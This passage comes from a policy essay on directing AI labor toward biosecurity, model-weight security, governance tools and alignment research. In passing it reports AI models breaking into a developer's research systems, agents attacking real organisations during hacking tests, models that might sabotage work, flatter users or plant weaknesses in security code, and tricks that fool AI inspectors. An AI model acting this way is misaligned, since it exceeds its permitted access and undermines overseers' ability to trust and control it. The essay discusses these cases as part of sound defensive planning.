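In a forum post, Ajeya Cotra put the existential risk from AI at about 20% to 30% and from biology at about 1% to 3%, but still advised many generalists working on AI safety to consider moving to biosecurity, because it was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work left. Snyder-Beattie counted fewer than 100 people working full-time on strategies for the worst biological catastrophes.

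The midpoints of the ranges are 25% for AI risk and 2% for biological risk. If Snyder-Beattie's plan halves the biological risk, it removes one percentage point. AI safety work would have to cut its own risk by a twenty-fifth to do as much good. Nobody knows whether another billion dollars or so would achieve that, but the bar isn't absurdly high, so the case for biosecurity isn't overwhelming even if the plan works as well as its supporters hope.

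There are two reasons to prioritize biosecurity more than these figures suggest. First, Cotra guessed that the 1% to 3% excludes attacks by a misaligned AI, and masks and clean air would make those attacks less effective too. Second, the figures cover only threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, but a much less severe pandemic could still close the window, for instance by keeping data center and power plant staff at home for a year. However, one reader replied that there was little evidence for any existential risk from biology. Cotra cited mirror life in response, but also said that biology was not Cotra's field and that the numbers came partly from Snyder-Beattie.

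Cotra's advice was about people's careers, however, and doesn't carry over directly to AI labor. The straightforward work includes starting organisations, stockpiling masks and engineering new equipment. A foundation could accept the advice completely, move its staff and money into biosecurity, and still have most of its AI agents work on alignment.

### Research that also helps attackers

Some biodefence research could make an attack easier. Understanding how a virus escapes the immune system, for example, can help a vaccine designer or someone trying to defeat the vaccine. Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) mentions five cases in which people hid their country while asking Claude for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts, and one of the projects may have had links to a state or military group, according to Portside.

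OpenAI vets the institutions that get access, monitors how they use the model and withdraws access if necessary. It also bans work on dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful. These precautions are sensible, but a planner can avoid much of the misuse risk by choosing tasks that are no use to an attacker, such as designing a cheaper mask or planning deliveries. Screening software needs more care, because attackers could learn from its test results what it misses. Research on the pathogens themselves should stay with specialists in secure laboratories, even if that means leaving some AI labor unused.

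### With a year to go

The table sorts tasks for a planner who expects a biological attack to close the window in about a year. The entries are judgements based on the delivery times above.

| Layer | Worth AI labor now | Probably too late to start |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Upgrade the software and test it for gaps | Get suppliers in every country to screen |
| Early detection | Improve the analysis of samples that people already collect | Build a worldwide sampling network |
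| Respirators | Simplify the design and plan deliveries | Begin a campaign for a government stockpile |
| Indoor air | Develop and test a guide to improvised filters | Install far-UVC lamps in most buildings |
| Vaccines and treatments | Prepare trial plans and help choose candidates | Invent new kinds of antiviral or build new factories |

Money can still help a lot where AI labor can't. With $300 million, a foundation could buy 6 million respirators at today's price of about $50, or 30 million if a new design brought the price down to $10. Spending two or three months on the design is worthwhile if factories can make the cheaper masks in the remaining nine or ten months. If the manufacturers doubt they can, the foundation should order existing masks at once for the workers who would be hardest to replace, and use the cheaper design for a second order.

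The agents should do the design and delivery work first, because the factories can't start production until it is done. They can work on screening software and sewage analysis at the same time, since each improvement is useful as soon as someone installs it. These jobs would probably take up only a small part of a large supply of AI labor, leaving the rest for other risks.

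## If weight theft binds first: securing AI developers

Much of the protection against misuse depends on a developer's safeguards, which stop working once someone steals the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, points out that a thief can even remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. This is the main argument for securing the weights first.

### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why weights are attractive to thieves. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training. The developer can't disable a stolen copy of a model the way it can change a stolen password. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

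Theft also wipes out the lead that gives developers time for careful work. A developer six months ahead of its closest rival might plan to spend four of those months on safety tests, but it would be under pressure to cut the tests short if the rival copied its model in the first week. IFP similarly treats protecting weights as a way to extend the American lead and gain time to manage automated research.

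Todd notes that weak security also makes it easier for AI agents to escape from their developer or hack another one, so securing developers helps protect against misalignment as well as theft.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then described five levels of security, each building on the measures of the levels below it.

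| Level | Attackers it should probably withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who accessed what |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
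| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, eight independent layers |

The biggest change comes between levels 3 and 4. At level 4, the attackers include state agencies that can run more than 100 operations of that level a year. Level 5 covers the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve level 5 security.

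The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Levels 4 and 5 are therefore more useful as lists of protections to build than as guarantees about which attackers they will stop.

### What level 5 would look like, and where developers stand

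The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading AI companies, has since begun working out the details. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack equivalent to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

In this design, the developer does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights sit in isolated "weight enclaves" that run only tested and digitally signed code. Hardware at each enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. AI models can still run research experiments, but on confined machines outside the enclaves.

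The task force wants developers to have the option of level 5 security by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. This option is mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research. Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's figures makes nearly full automation plausible by the end of 2027, so the strongest security could easily arrive a year too late.

Developers are still well short of it. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading companies were between levels 2 and 3, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* more recently put them at roughly level 3. In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights. The controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

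Outsiders can't easily check such descriptions, because publishing the details would help attackers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company's promise to withstand corporate spies also covers spies at its cloud partners, such as Google and Amazon, and that Anthropic probably isn't keeping that promise. The July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into parts of the company's research systems, is another reason to doubt that every leading developer has reached a solid level 3.

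### Engineering that AI can speed up

AI is already good at much of the work of securing software. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws without help. A developer can use such a model to find flaws in its own systems and install the fixes itself, without waiting for the volunteers who maintain public software.

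The best first step is probably to make those systems smaller. Every program that can access the weights gives an attacker another way in, and Thiergart thinks level 5 will require developers to simplify their systems radically. AI agents can trace which programs access the weights, remove the unnecessary ones and rewrite the rest. They can also run the old and new versions to check that the results match.

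A few components are small and important enough to justify a machine-checked proof. One is the program that checks a signature before letting code into an enclave. RAND also calls for formal verification of key hardware at its level 5.

Today's AI chips can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to smuggle data out. Chipmakers could fix this in future designs, but Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a developer might save years by limiting its existing chips to small programs that it has verified can't leak data, alone or in combination. This would make the developer's software more complicated, but AI can help write and verify the programs. A new chip would still take time to put into production, however much research labor was available.

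AI can also help reduce access to model weights. Agents can find unused permissions and build tools that let researchers run experiments without handling the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or impractical. Better tools would narrow this disagreement, because researchers who want to test a model rarely need to copy it.

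Someone with legitimate access may still abuse it. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. AI can read far more activity logs than a human team could, but thieves are rare, so most alarms will be false. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 2,000 innocent employees each month, investigators will have 20 false cases a month even if there is no thief. People should make the final judgement, since an innocent person could lose their job over a mistake.

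Finally, agents can test the defences after every major change by trying to steal a dummy set of weights. RAND includes automated theft attempts at level 4. The tests need to run on a sealed network, because the agents in last summer's hacking tests attacked real organisations when they could reach the internet.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Limiting outgoing data is the most distinctive of these defences. It suits model weights because those of a leading model take up terabytes, whereas a stolen password fits in a text message. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB through its connection, even if they fully control the computers inside.

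The time a thief needs is

days = size of the weights / (daily limit × thief's share of the connection)

The developer can't set the limit below what it needs to send to customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a companion post to the paper, uses round figures of 1 terabyte (TB, or 1,000 GB) for the model and 1 TB a day for customer traffic. At those figures, a thief who took over the whole connection could copy the model in one day.

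Compression improves this because text shrinks much more than weights do. A small language model on each side of the boundary predicts the next word, so the large model's computers only have to send corrections to the predictions. In the researchers' tests, this cut ordinary chat text to about a fifth of its size, or a tenth if they first trained the small model on the right subject. For mathematics and code, asking the large model to shorten its answers before compressing them brought the figure to about a twentieth or less.

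The table applies these figures to the 1 TB model. The last column is for a thief who uses only a tenth of the connection's bandwidth to avoid notice.

| How the developer sends text | Daily limit | Thief takes the whole connection | Thief takes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 10 days |
| Compressed to a fifth | 200 GB | 5 days | 50 days |
| Compressed to a tenth | 100 GB | 10 days | 100 days |
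| Shortened and compressed to a twentieth | 50 GB | 20 days | 200 days |

A thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer, so somebody would probably notice within hours. Slower theft is the bigger worry. OpenAI's security staff uncovered July's intrusion about seven weeks after another team had noticed some of the behaviour. A thief who went undetected for that long could copy nearly all of the model at the 200 GB limit, but only about half at 100 GB. At 50 GB, copying the whole model would take more than six months, and by then a free model might be about as good.

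Actual theft times could be longer or shorter. One reader of the post estimated that leading models take up 1 to 10 TB and that each data center sends out 1 to 10 TB of text a day. A 10 TB model with 1 TB of daily traffic would take ten times as long to steal as the table shows. But all the times halve if the developer needs twice the average capacity for busy hours, if the thief can compress the weights to half their size, or if the thief can copy different parts from two data centers at once.

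The companion post extends the idea by having a weak model outside the boundary ask the strong one yes-or-no questions, so each answer takes a single bit. Depending on the test, ten answers let the weak model solve 7% to 72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved. On the easier tests, though, it did nearly as well by answering its own questions. The method isn't reliable enough for customers yet.

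Experts disagree about how well these measures would work. Some of RAND's interviewees called output limits incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. Ryan Greenblatt set out the compression idea in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He gave it about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance of being a useful defence even without such a guarantee. Anthropic has introduced early limits, which it uses mostly to spot and block unusual traffic, and expects to lower them over time.

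A limit also doesn't stop a thief who carries out a memory card or uses the model from inside the network. Greenblatt therefore wants a building with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves.

### What AI labor can't supply

Thiergart and colleagues covered the slowest parts of level 5 first because developers can't add them at short notice. Chip security features take years to develop, and a developer has to ask for them before the chipmaker finishes the design. Commercial AI chips still have security gaps, and their makers generally don't promise protection against physical tampering.

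Buildings take time too. The draft requires windowless rooms that block radio signals, with double-door entrances that stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee. AI can help with the plans, but builders still have to construct the rooms and inspectors have to approve them.

Vetting staff may be harder still. A private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting could be good enough for level 5. Thiergart says elsewhere that American security clearances are too slow for the industry and that many of its technical staff aren't US citizens. A company may therefore have to choose between weaker vetting and losing people it can't easily replace.

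Level 5 would also slow research. Engineers could no longer write and run code directly inside an enclave and would have to submit even small fixes for testing and signing. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. In RAND's interviews, the measures that would reduce productivity most were also among the most controversial. AI can make some of these measures less disruptive, but only the company's leaders can decide to accept the remaining slowdown while a rival is catching up.

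A developer that starts now could probably limit outgoing data, cut access rights and simplify its code within a year. These changes would greatly improve its security but wouldn't bring it to level 5. The developer should also order the hardware and start on the buildings now if it expects to need them in 2028.

Governments could help with the slow parts. IFP recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing center agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Foundations can contribute less because they can't rewrite a company's private code, but they could pay for open designs that every developer can use.

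### Trusting the AI that builds the locks

An AI that writes a developer's security code could leave a weakness in it, by accident or on purpose. This is especially worrying if the code is also meant to contain the AI. Even an aligned model could miss a weakness, because attackers can plant material in the data a company brings in that is designed to fool AI code reviewers. Thiergart and colleagues require screening for such material but concede that nobody can yet detect it reliably. They also leave defences specific to misaligned AI to later drafts.

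This is a good reason to limit how much security depends on the AI's honesty. A proof checker gives the same answer whoever wrote the proof, and a model from another company can review the rest of the code. People should themselves build and inspect the device that limits outgoing data, because it is simple enough for them to understand and still works if every other computer is compromised. Thiergart thinks that no design could contain superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find something better.

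### If a determined state gets in anyway

Todd agrees that developers probably can't keep out a determined state at present. He replies that better security still reduces the number of groups that can steal a model and makes the theft take longer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state has a 30% chance of stealing a model this year and four weaker groups have a 10% chance each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 54%. Security that stops the four weaker groups but doesn't hinder the state cuts this to 30%. It also prevents the thefts most likely to lead to the model being sold, since a state has more reason to keep it secret.

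Delay matters just as much in a short window. If better security turns a two-month operation into an eight-month one, the developer gains six months to finish its safety work, even if the thief eventually succeeds. Todd's reply is convincing for levels 3 and 4 but weaker for the most expensive parts of level 5, which are worth their cost only if they stop or seriously delay the strongest states.

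### If rivals catch up without stealing

A rival may not need to steal the weights. Free models already take only about half a year to match the cyberattack abilities of released closed models, and rivals can also learn how a developer trains its models. In a follow-up report, RAND describes such training insights as far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some are only a few lines long, so a limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop them from leaking.

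Thiergart replies that sabotage would still be a danger if China caught up. When AI does most of the research, a rival that quietly damaged a company's training data or models could set the company back by months, perhaps permanently. That is a strong reason to protect the systems, but preventing sabotage takes somewhat different work from preventing theft. Limiting outgoing data doesn't stop anyone from corrupting a model, though carefully controlling what enters the network might.

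If rivals are likely to catch up within a few months anyway, a planner should put less labor into protecting the weights of models already on sale. The planner should put much more into protecting an unreleased model that can automate research, because a thief could use even a short lead to build something better.

Security could also encourage racing. A reader who reviewed *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* worries that strong protection against states would make the AI race feel safer to join, which would be harmful if the world needs a long pause, but still thinks preventing theft is probably good on balance. That seems right, since if a developer pauses with poor security, a thief may steal its model and keep developing it.

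### Who gets locked out

Tight security can also concentrate power. IFP warns that a company using far better models internally than it offers the public could gain great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. If only a few dozen people can reach the best model, fewer employees can notice and report abuse. Developers should therefore separate the ability to copy a model from the ability to see how the company uses it. An outside auditor, for example, can check records of internal use without access to the weights.

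Outside researchers, such as the METR team that assessed Anthropic, would lose access as well. Under the level 5 draft, anyone without the highest clearance would need a constant escort in the protected rooms. Thiergart isn't sure that a company could keep serving a model to customers at level 5, so a foundation that planned to rent the best models for biodefence might be unable to.

A developer can avoid some of this by planning for outside researchers from the start. It could let them submit experiments that run inside an enclave and return only the results, which would usually be small enough to stay under the outgoing limit. Agents could check the submissions and prepare them for signing, so outside research doesn't have to wait behind the company's own work.

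## If structural disruption binds first: strengthening governance capacity

A developer with perfect security can still misuse its own best model, and two governments can go to war over AI that nobody has stolen. Neither danger comes from a flaw that engineers could patch. AI labor could help people understand what is happening, reach agreements and check that everyone keeps them, but only if those in power are willing to use that help.

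### Four routes to disruption

The fastest route to structural disruption is a seizure of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that taking over a country has so far required the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that does their jobs would remove this check. A head of state might deploy military AI that obeys only them. A few people at an AI developer might build a hidden loyalty to themselves into models that governments then rely on, or keep the strongest AI capabilities to themselves for long enough to use them to seize power.

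*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without anyone seizing it. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which is partly why they serve people's interests. As AI takes over these roles, people gradually lose influence over both. Losing influence in one area also weakens their influence in others, since a company that employs hardly anyone can still spend its profits on lobbying.

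*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) concentrates on incentives. A government that gets its income from oil can neglect its schools and still fund itself, and governments and companies that get their income from AI would likewise have less reason to invest in people. The comparison with oil is also mildly encouraging, because Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have shared in the money. This suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a lot.

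Finally, institutions may not be able to make decisions about AI quickly enough. IFP writes that the US government lacks the institutions to keep up with technical progress, and that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. At that rate, a law that takes a year to pass would apply to models with about five times the cyber capabilities of the ones that prompted it. Officials that far behind might do nothing, rush into a ban, or mistake a rival's research for preparations for an attack.

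A seizure of power or a disastrous decision could plausibly bind first in a one-year window. The loss of influence and the weaker incentives would probably take many years to do comparable harm, although rules governments adopt during the window could make both harder to reverse.

### Where AI tools could help

Forethought describes two groups of tools for problems like these. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers, help people see what is coming and work out what is true. Coordination tools help them act together, for instance by supporting negotiations or checking whether a country is complying with a treaty.

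Officials who can't keep up with AI could use nearly all of these tools. The most relevant to seizures of power is an oversight tool described in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. An AI reads an institution's internal records in a sealed environment, compares them with the institution's public statements, and flags contradictions to a human overseer. The paper's example is Britain's Post Office, where a faulty computer system called Horizon led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. In a defence ministry, a similar tool might find military AI that takes orders from one person.

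Existing systems can do the basic comparison fairly reliably, according to Forethought, but catching an institution that doctors its records is much harder. People plotting a coup would try to do that, so overseers would also need records that the plotters don't control.

The tools help least with the slow loss of influence. Workers can learn from a forecast that they are losing bargaining power, but regaining it would take something like new tax or ownership laws, and people would have to get those passed while they still had enough influence to do so.

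### How good AI forecasts are

Forecasting is the best-tested of these tools, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often require judgement about one-off events, for which past data isn't enough.

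The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would compare on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a good objection to this fixed baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also lists this weakness.

The other objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a system can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) looked at all 527 forecasters tested by August and found none that had clearly beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

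Copying the market price probably isn't the whole explanation. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 harder questions. Combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, which wouldn't happen if the system had only copied the price.

Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, professionals and AI bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score per question of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

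| Contest | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team is better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also matters, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), by a former sceptic who now works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August.

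A government can therefore get forecasts about as good as those of top professionals, quickly and for thousands of questions. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes how officials might request a forecast as easily as they search the web, then explore the possible consequences of each option.

It is much less clear whether AI can do the second part. An official deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know how the restriction would change the chance of a war or a cyberattack. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. These forecasts are hard to test because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had made the other choice.

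### Helping people agree

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built. Members of a group write their opinions, the AI drafts a statement they might all accept, and it revises the draft after they criticise it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarises the results. The AI found common ground better than human mediators did, people approved of the revised statements more than the first drafts, and groups ended up less divided than they began. The first drafts represented majorities and minorities fairly, but the revised ones gave minorities too much weight. A large country negotiating with several small ones might well object to that.

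AI can also prepare people for a discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans, in 391 groups of three, to spend seven minutes on one of three activities before discussing a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. They talked with a chatbot that questioned them about their views, answered similar questions alone in writing, or watched an unrelated video.

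Groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions, scoring 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the groups that wrote alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical chatbot group did better than about 62% of the video groups. Groups with members on both sides of the issue accounted for the improvement, which is promising for negotiations.

The researchers used the same AI model as the chatbot and as the main judge of the discussions, so its scores might be biased toward the kind of reasoning it had just encouraged. The scores agreed well with those from another company's model and with human ratings of 108 messages. Still, the participants were anonymous strangers in a text chat who didn't have to give anything up, while diplomats have to make concessions and answer to their governments at home.

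People's time is the next limit. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but that every participant must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf.

Forethought suggests something similar for negotiations. Each side tells its own AI delegate what it wants, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral AI mediator that can hear secrets without passing them on. Suppose one company would accept outside inspections if its rival did too, but fears looking weak if it says so first. If the rival is in the same position, the mediator can propose inspections for both without revealing who was willing.

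Both sides might still mislead the mediator to get a better deal, and theorists have proved that no design can completely prevent this without giving up many good deals. Forethought also concedes that nobody can yet make such a system secure enough for high-stakes talks, or ensure that a delegate serves its client's real interests instead of flattering the client. So Cotra's doubts about AI as a negotiator still seem reasonable for treaties, though the tools could already help diplomats prepare.

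### Checking an agreement while revealing only the verdict

Many agreements fail because neither side can check the other without seeing its secrets. Suppose two countries agree that their developers won't train leading models on research about making viruses more dangerous. Each wants proof, but neither will show its training data to a rival. The following example of how an AI inspector could work combines ideas from Forethought and IFP with some invented details.

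1. Both countries agree on the exact question and on which AI will answer it. Each tests its own copy of the inspector for hidden loyalties.
2. Technicians from both countries install the inspector on a sealed computer at the developer's data center. The computer can send out only a very short answer.
3. The developer loads its training data and the records of what its chips have been doing. The inspector asks for anything that seems to be missing.
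4. The inspector searches for banned material and compares the records with outside evidence, such as the data center's electricity use.
5. It gives one of three verdicts: no breach found, breach found, or not enough access to tell. The technicians then wipe the computer.
6. Officials decide how to respond.

A choice among three verdicts carries less than two bits of information, so nobody could use it to smuggle out model weights or training data. Without the third verdict, a developer could pass by hiding its records.

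But revealing so little makes mistakes hard to correct. If the inspector wrongly finds a breach in 1% of inspections, and each country has one inspection a week, there is a 65% chance of at least one false accusation in a year. With an error rate of 0.01%, the chance is about 1%. Unless the inspector is that reliable, finding a breach should lead to a fuller inspection instead of an immediate penalty. The countries also need to agree on test cases beforehand, because they may disagree in good faith about which papers count as dangerous.

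IFP warns that a developer could also plant text that tricks the inspector. It recommends using several methods and checking that they agree.

| Method | What it shows | How a cheat might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Meters on the data center | Whether the chips seem to be training a model or serving customers | Make training use power in the same pattern as customer service |
| Secure features in the chips | Facts about the code that the chips are running | Tamper with the chips |
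| Spot checks | Whether a rerun of a job matches what the developer declared | Do the forbidden work on undeclared chips |
| AI inspector | An answer to one agreed question | Forge the records or trick the AI |

Spot checks are the easiest to analyse. If a share f of the declared jobs break the agreement and inspectors rerun n jobs at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

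If 1% of the jobs are violations, 300 reruns give a 95% chance of catching one, however many jobs there are in total. If only 0.01% are violations, the chance falls to 3%. Spot checks are therefore much more likely to catch a large forbidden project than a small one. They cannot detect a secret data center, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to track where rivals keep their chips.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tested a component that could reduce the computation needed for reruns. While a model writes, the data center saves a small fingerprint of its internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (roughly 24 words). A checker recomputes the fingerprint much faster than the model wrote the text. In the tests, the method caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But it covers only running a model, not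 training it, and the checker needs access to the model, so a rival's checker would have to stay inside the sealed room.

A cryptographic proof could convince a rival without revealing the model. These proofs are still too slow for everyday use. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that the established method takes minutes of computing for each query to a large model. IFP mentions a prize competition that paid over $4 million for faster cryptography of this kind and produced average speedups of 2.3 to 11.3 times. Speeding up these proofs suits AI labor very well because a computer can check both whether a proof is valid and how long it took.

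### Institutions that could use the tools

IFP's institutional proposals begin with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, a figure it earlier proposed alongside a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, suggested $50 million to $100 million. IFP cares even more about the center's independence. IFP wants CAISI to report directly to a senior White House or cabinet-level official and to place its own staff inside the leading AI companies, so that the government doesn't have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

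The second major proposal is a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to develop verification technology. No organisation is currently responsible for having this technology ready when a treaty requires it, and IFP says barely 50 people worldwide work on it, even by some optimistic counts. The consortium would pay research teams, run prize competitions and coordinate a pilot data center whose work outsiders could verify. It would also provide hardware for experiments, because a suitable cluster of chips might cost tens of millions of dollars.

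Government involvement would probably persuade more companies to cooperate, and diplomats could explain what a treaty would have to verify. But China might not trust equipment from a programme the US government helps run. IFP accepts that risk because it thinks speed matters more. It suggests using the AI dialogue the two countries began in September 2026 to discuss which methods both would accept. The equipment also gives attackers more ways into a data center, so developers will have to give up some security to use it.

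Most of this isn't work for AI agents. Congress has to vote for the money, CAISI has to hire people, and builders have to construct the data center. If CAISI got its full budget in the middle of the window, it might spend the rest of the window recruiting. A foundation can start sooner, since IFP says the consortium could begin as a purely philanthropic project. The field has only about 50 specialists, so agents that design, attack and repair verification systems could greatly increase the amount of research, as long as those specialists have time to review it.

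### If analysis isn't what is missing

Governments often fail to act on dangers they understand. A minister may know that an agreement would make everyone safer and still reject it because it would lose them votes or help a rival. IFP writes that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to redirect resources across government, companies and markets, and that managing very rapid progress will be impossible without a state authority that others trust. AI agents can write policy papers for such an authority, but they can't make people trust it.

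The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows how much the diagnosis matters. If officials honestly misjudged the reported bypass, a testing center that could check it within a day might have kept the models available, but better analysis would have changed nothing if they were pursuing a feud with the company.

Coordination tools may also help the wrong people. Forethought warns that confidential ones could enable price-fixing, crime rings and even coup plots. A plotter has always had to approach people who might report the plot. If each of 40 officers has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 87%. An AI that secretly identified likely allies, and so cut each officer's chance to 1%, would reduce the overall chance to 33%. (These numbers are invented, but the danger is clear enough.)

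Forethought replies that companies will build coordination tools anyway, and that early work can make them safer and more widely available. This argument is fairly convincing for ordinary business negotiation, where commercial incentives are strong, but it is a weaker reason for a foundation to build secret matchmaking tools itself. The foundation can do more good with tools that companies have less reason to build and that are harder to abuse, such as public forecasts, open mediation and oversight tools for legislatures and auditors.

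Planners also can't easily tell whether governance work has succeeded. Nobody can observe the war that a treaty prevented, so a planner can't estimate k for governance the way a software company can count installed patches. Some parts of the work can be measured, though. IFP proposes a contest in which teams get small clusters of chips, sign mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else cheated. The share of cheats that the teams catch would be a useful measure of verification technology. Researchers can also run an oversight tool on the internal emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, and see whether it finds what investigators found. Neither test would show whether a government is willing to use these tools.

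### The case that better judgement helps with everything

Supporters of these tools reply that better judgement reduces every other risk too. An agency with good forecasts would order masks earlier, and companies that could verify each other's promises would feel less pressure to skip safety tests. Forethought expects that a world with such tools might still fail, but only because its problems were too hard, not through "unforced errors".

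In the two-risk model, the planner adds up a project's effects on all the risks it reduces. Suppose there are four risks with equal remaining odds, and a unit of alignment research cuts misalignment risk by about 10%. Governance work would then do more good if a unit of it cut each of the four risks by more than about 2.5%. Nobody has measured an effect of even that size. The forecasting and discussion experiments tested accuracy and the quality of conversation, which are only indirectly related to the risk of catastrophe.

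The reply therefore justifies some governance work whichever risk a planner expects first, but it is too vague to justify a large share of the labor. A planner can make it more specific by asking who would use a tool, for which decision and by what date. For example, they could replace "Improve global decision-making" with "Give CAISI's staff a tested way to check a reported safeguard bypass within 24 hours, starting in March." AI agents could begin building the tests for this today.

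## If misalignment binds first: alignment research

The agents that patch hospital software, design masks and check treaties would mostly be copies of a few leading models. If those models have aims that nobody intended, all of this work may be worse than it looks. This risk is a large part of the case for putting alignment research first.

### The foundation argument

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that alignment is "sort of the foundation of everything else". AI systems help build their successors, which help build the next ones, so people need every system in the chain to be honest and willing to help them. IFP likewise warns that a model inclined to take harmful actions could make things worse if it were fully in charge of developing more advanced models.

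A fault can pass from one model to its successor in ordinary ways. For example, a model that flatters its users may give high marks to flattery when it grades its successor's answers during training, and any tests it designs may not cover it. Even a small risk per generation adds up. If, for illustration, each new generation has a 3% chance of picking up a lasting, undetected fault, the chance of at least one such fault in ten generations is about 26%.

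Alignment also makes the labor in every other portfolio more valuable, by an amount that depends on how likely misalignment is. If there is a 10% chance that the models are secretly sabotaging their work, removing that chance makes the rest of the labor about 11% more valuable (1/0.9). If the chance is 50%, removing it doubles the value. The argument is therefore much stronger for people who think sabotage is likely.

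It is also mainly an argument for making current models trustworthy. Trusting a patch that an agent writes this year depends on trusting the model that wrote it, not on knowing how to align superintelligence.

### Wiblin's doubt and Cotra's reply

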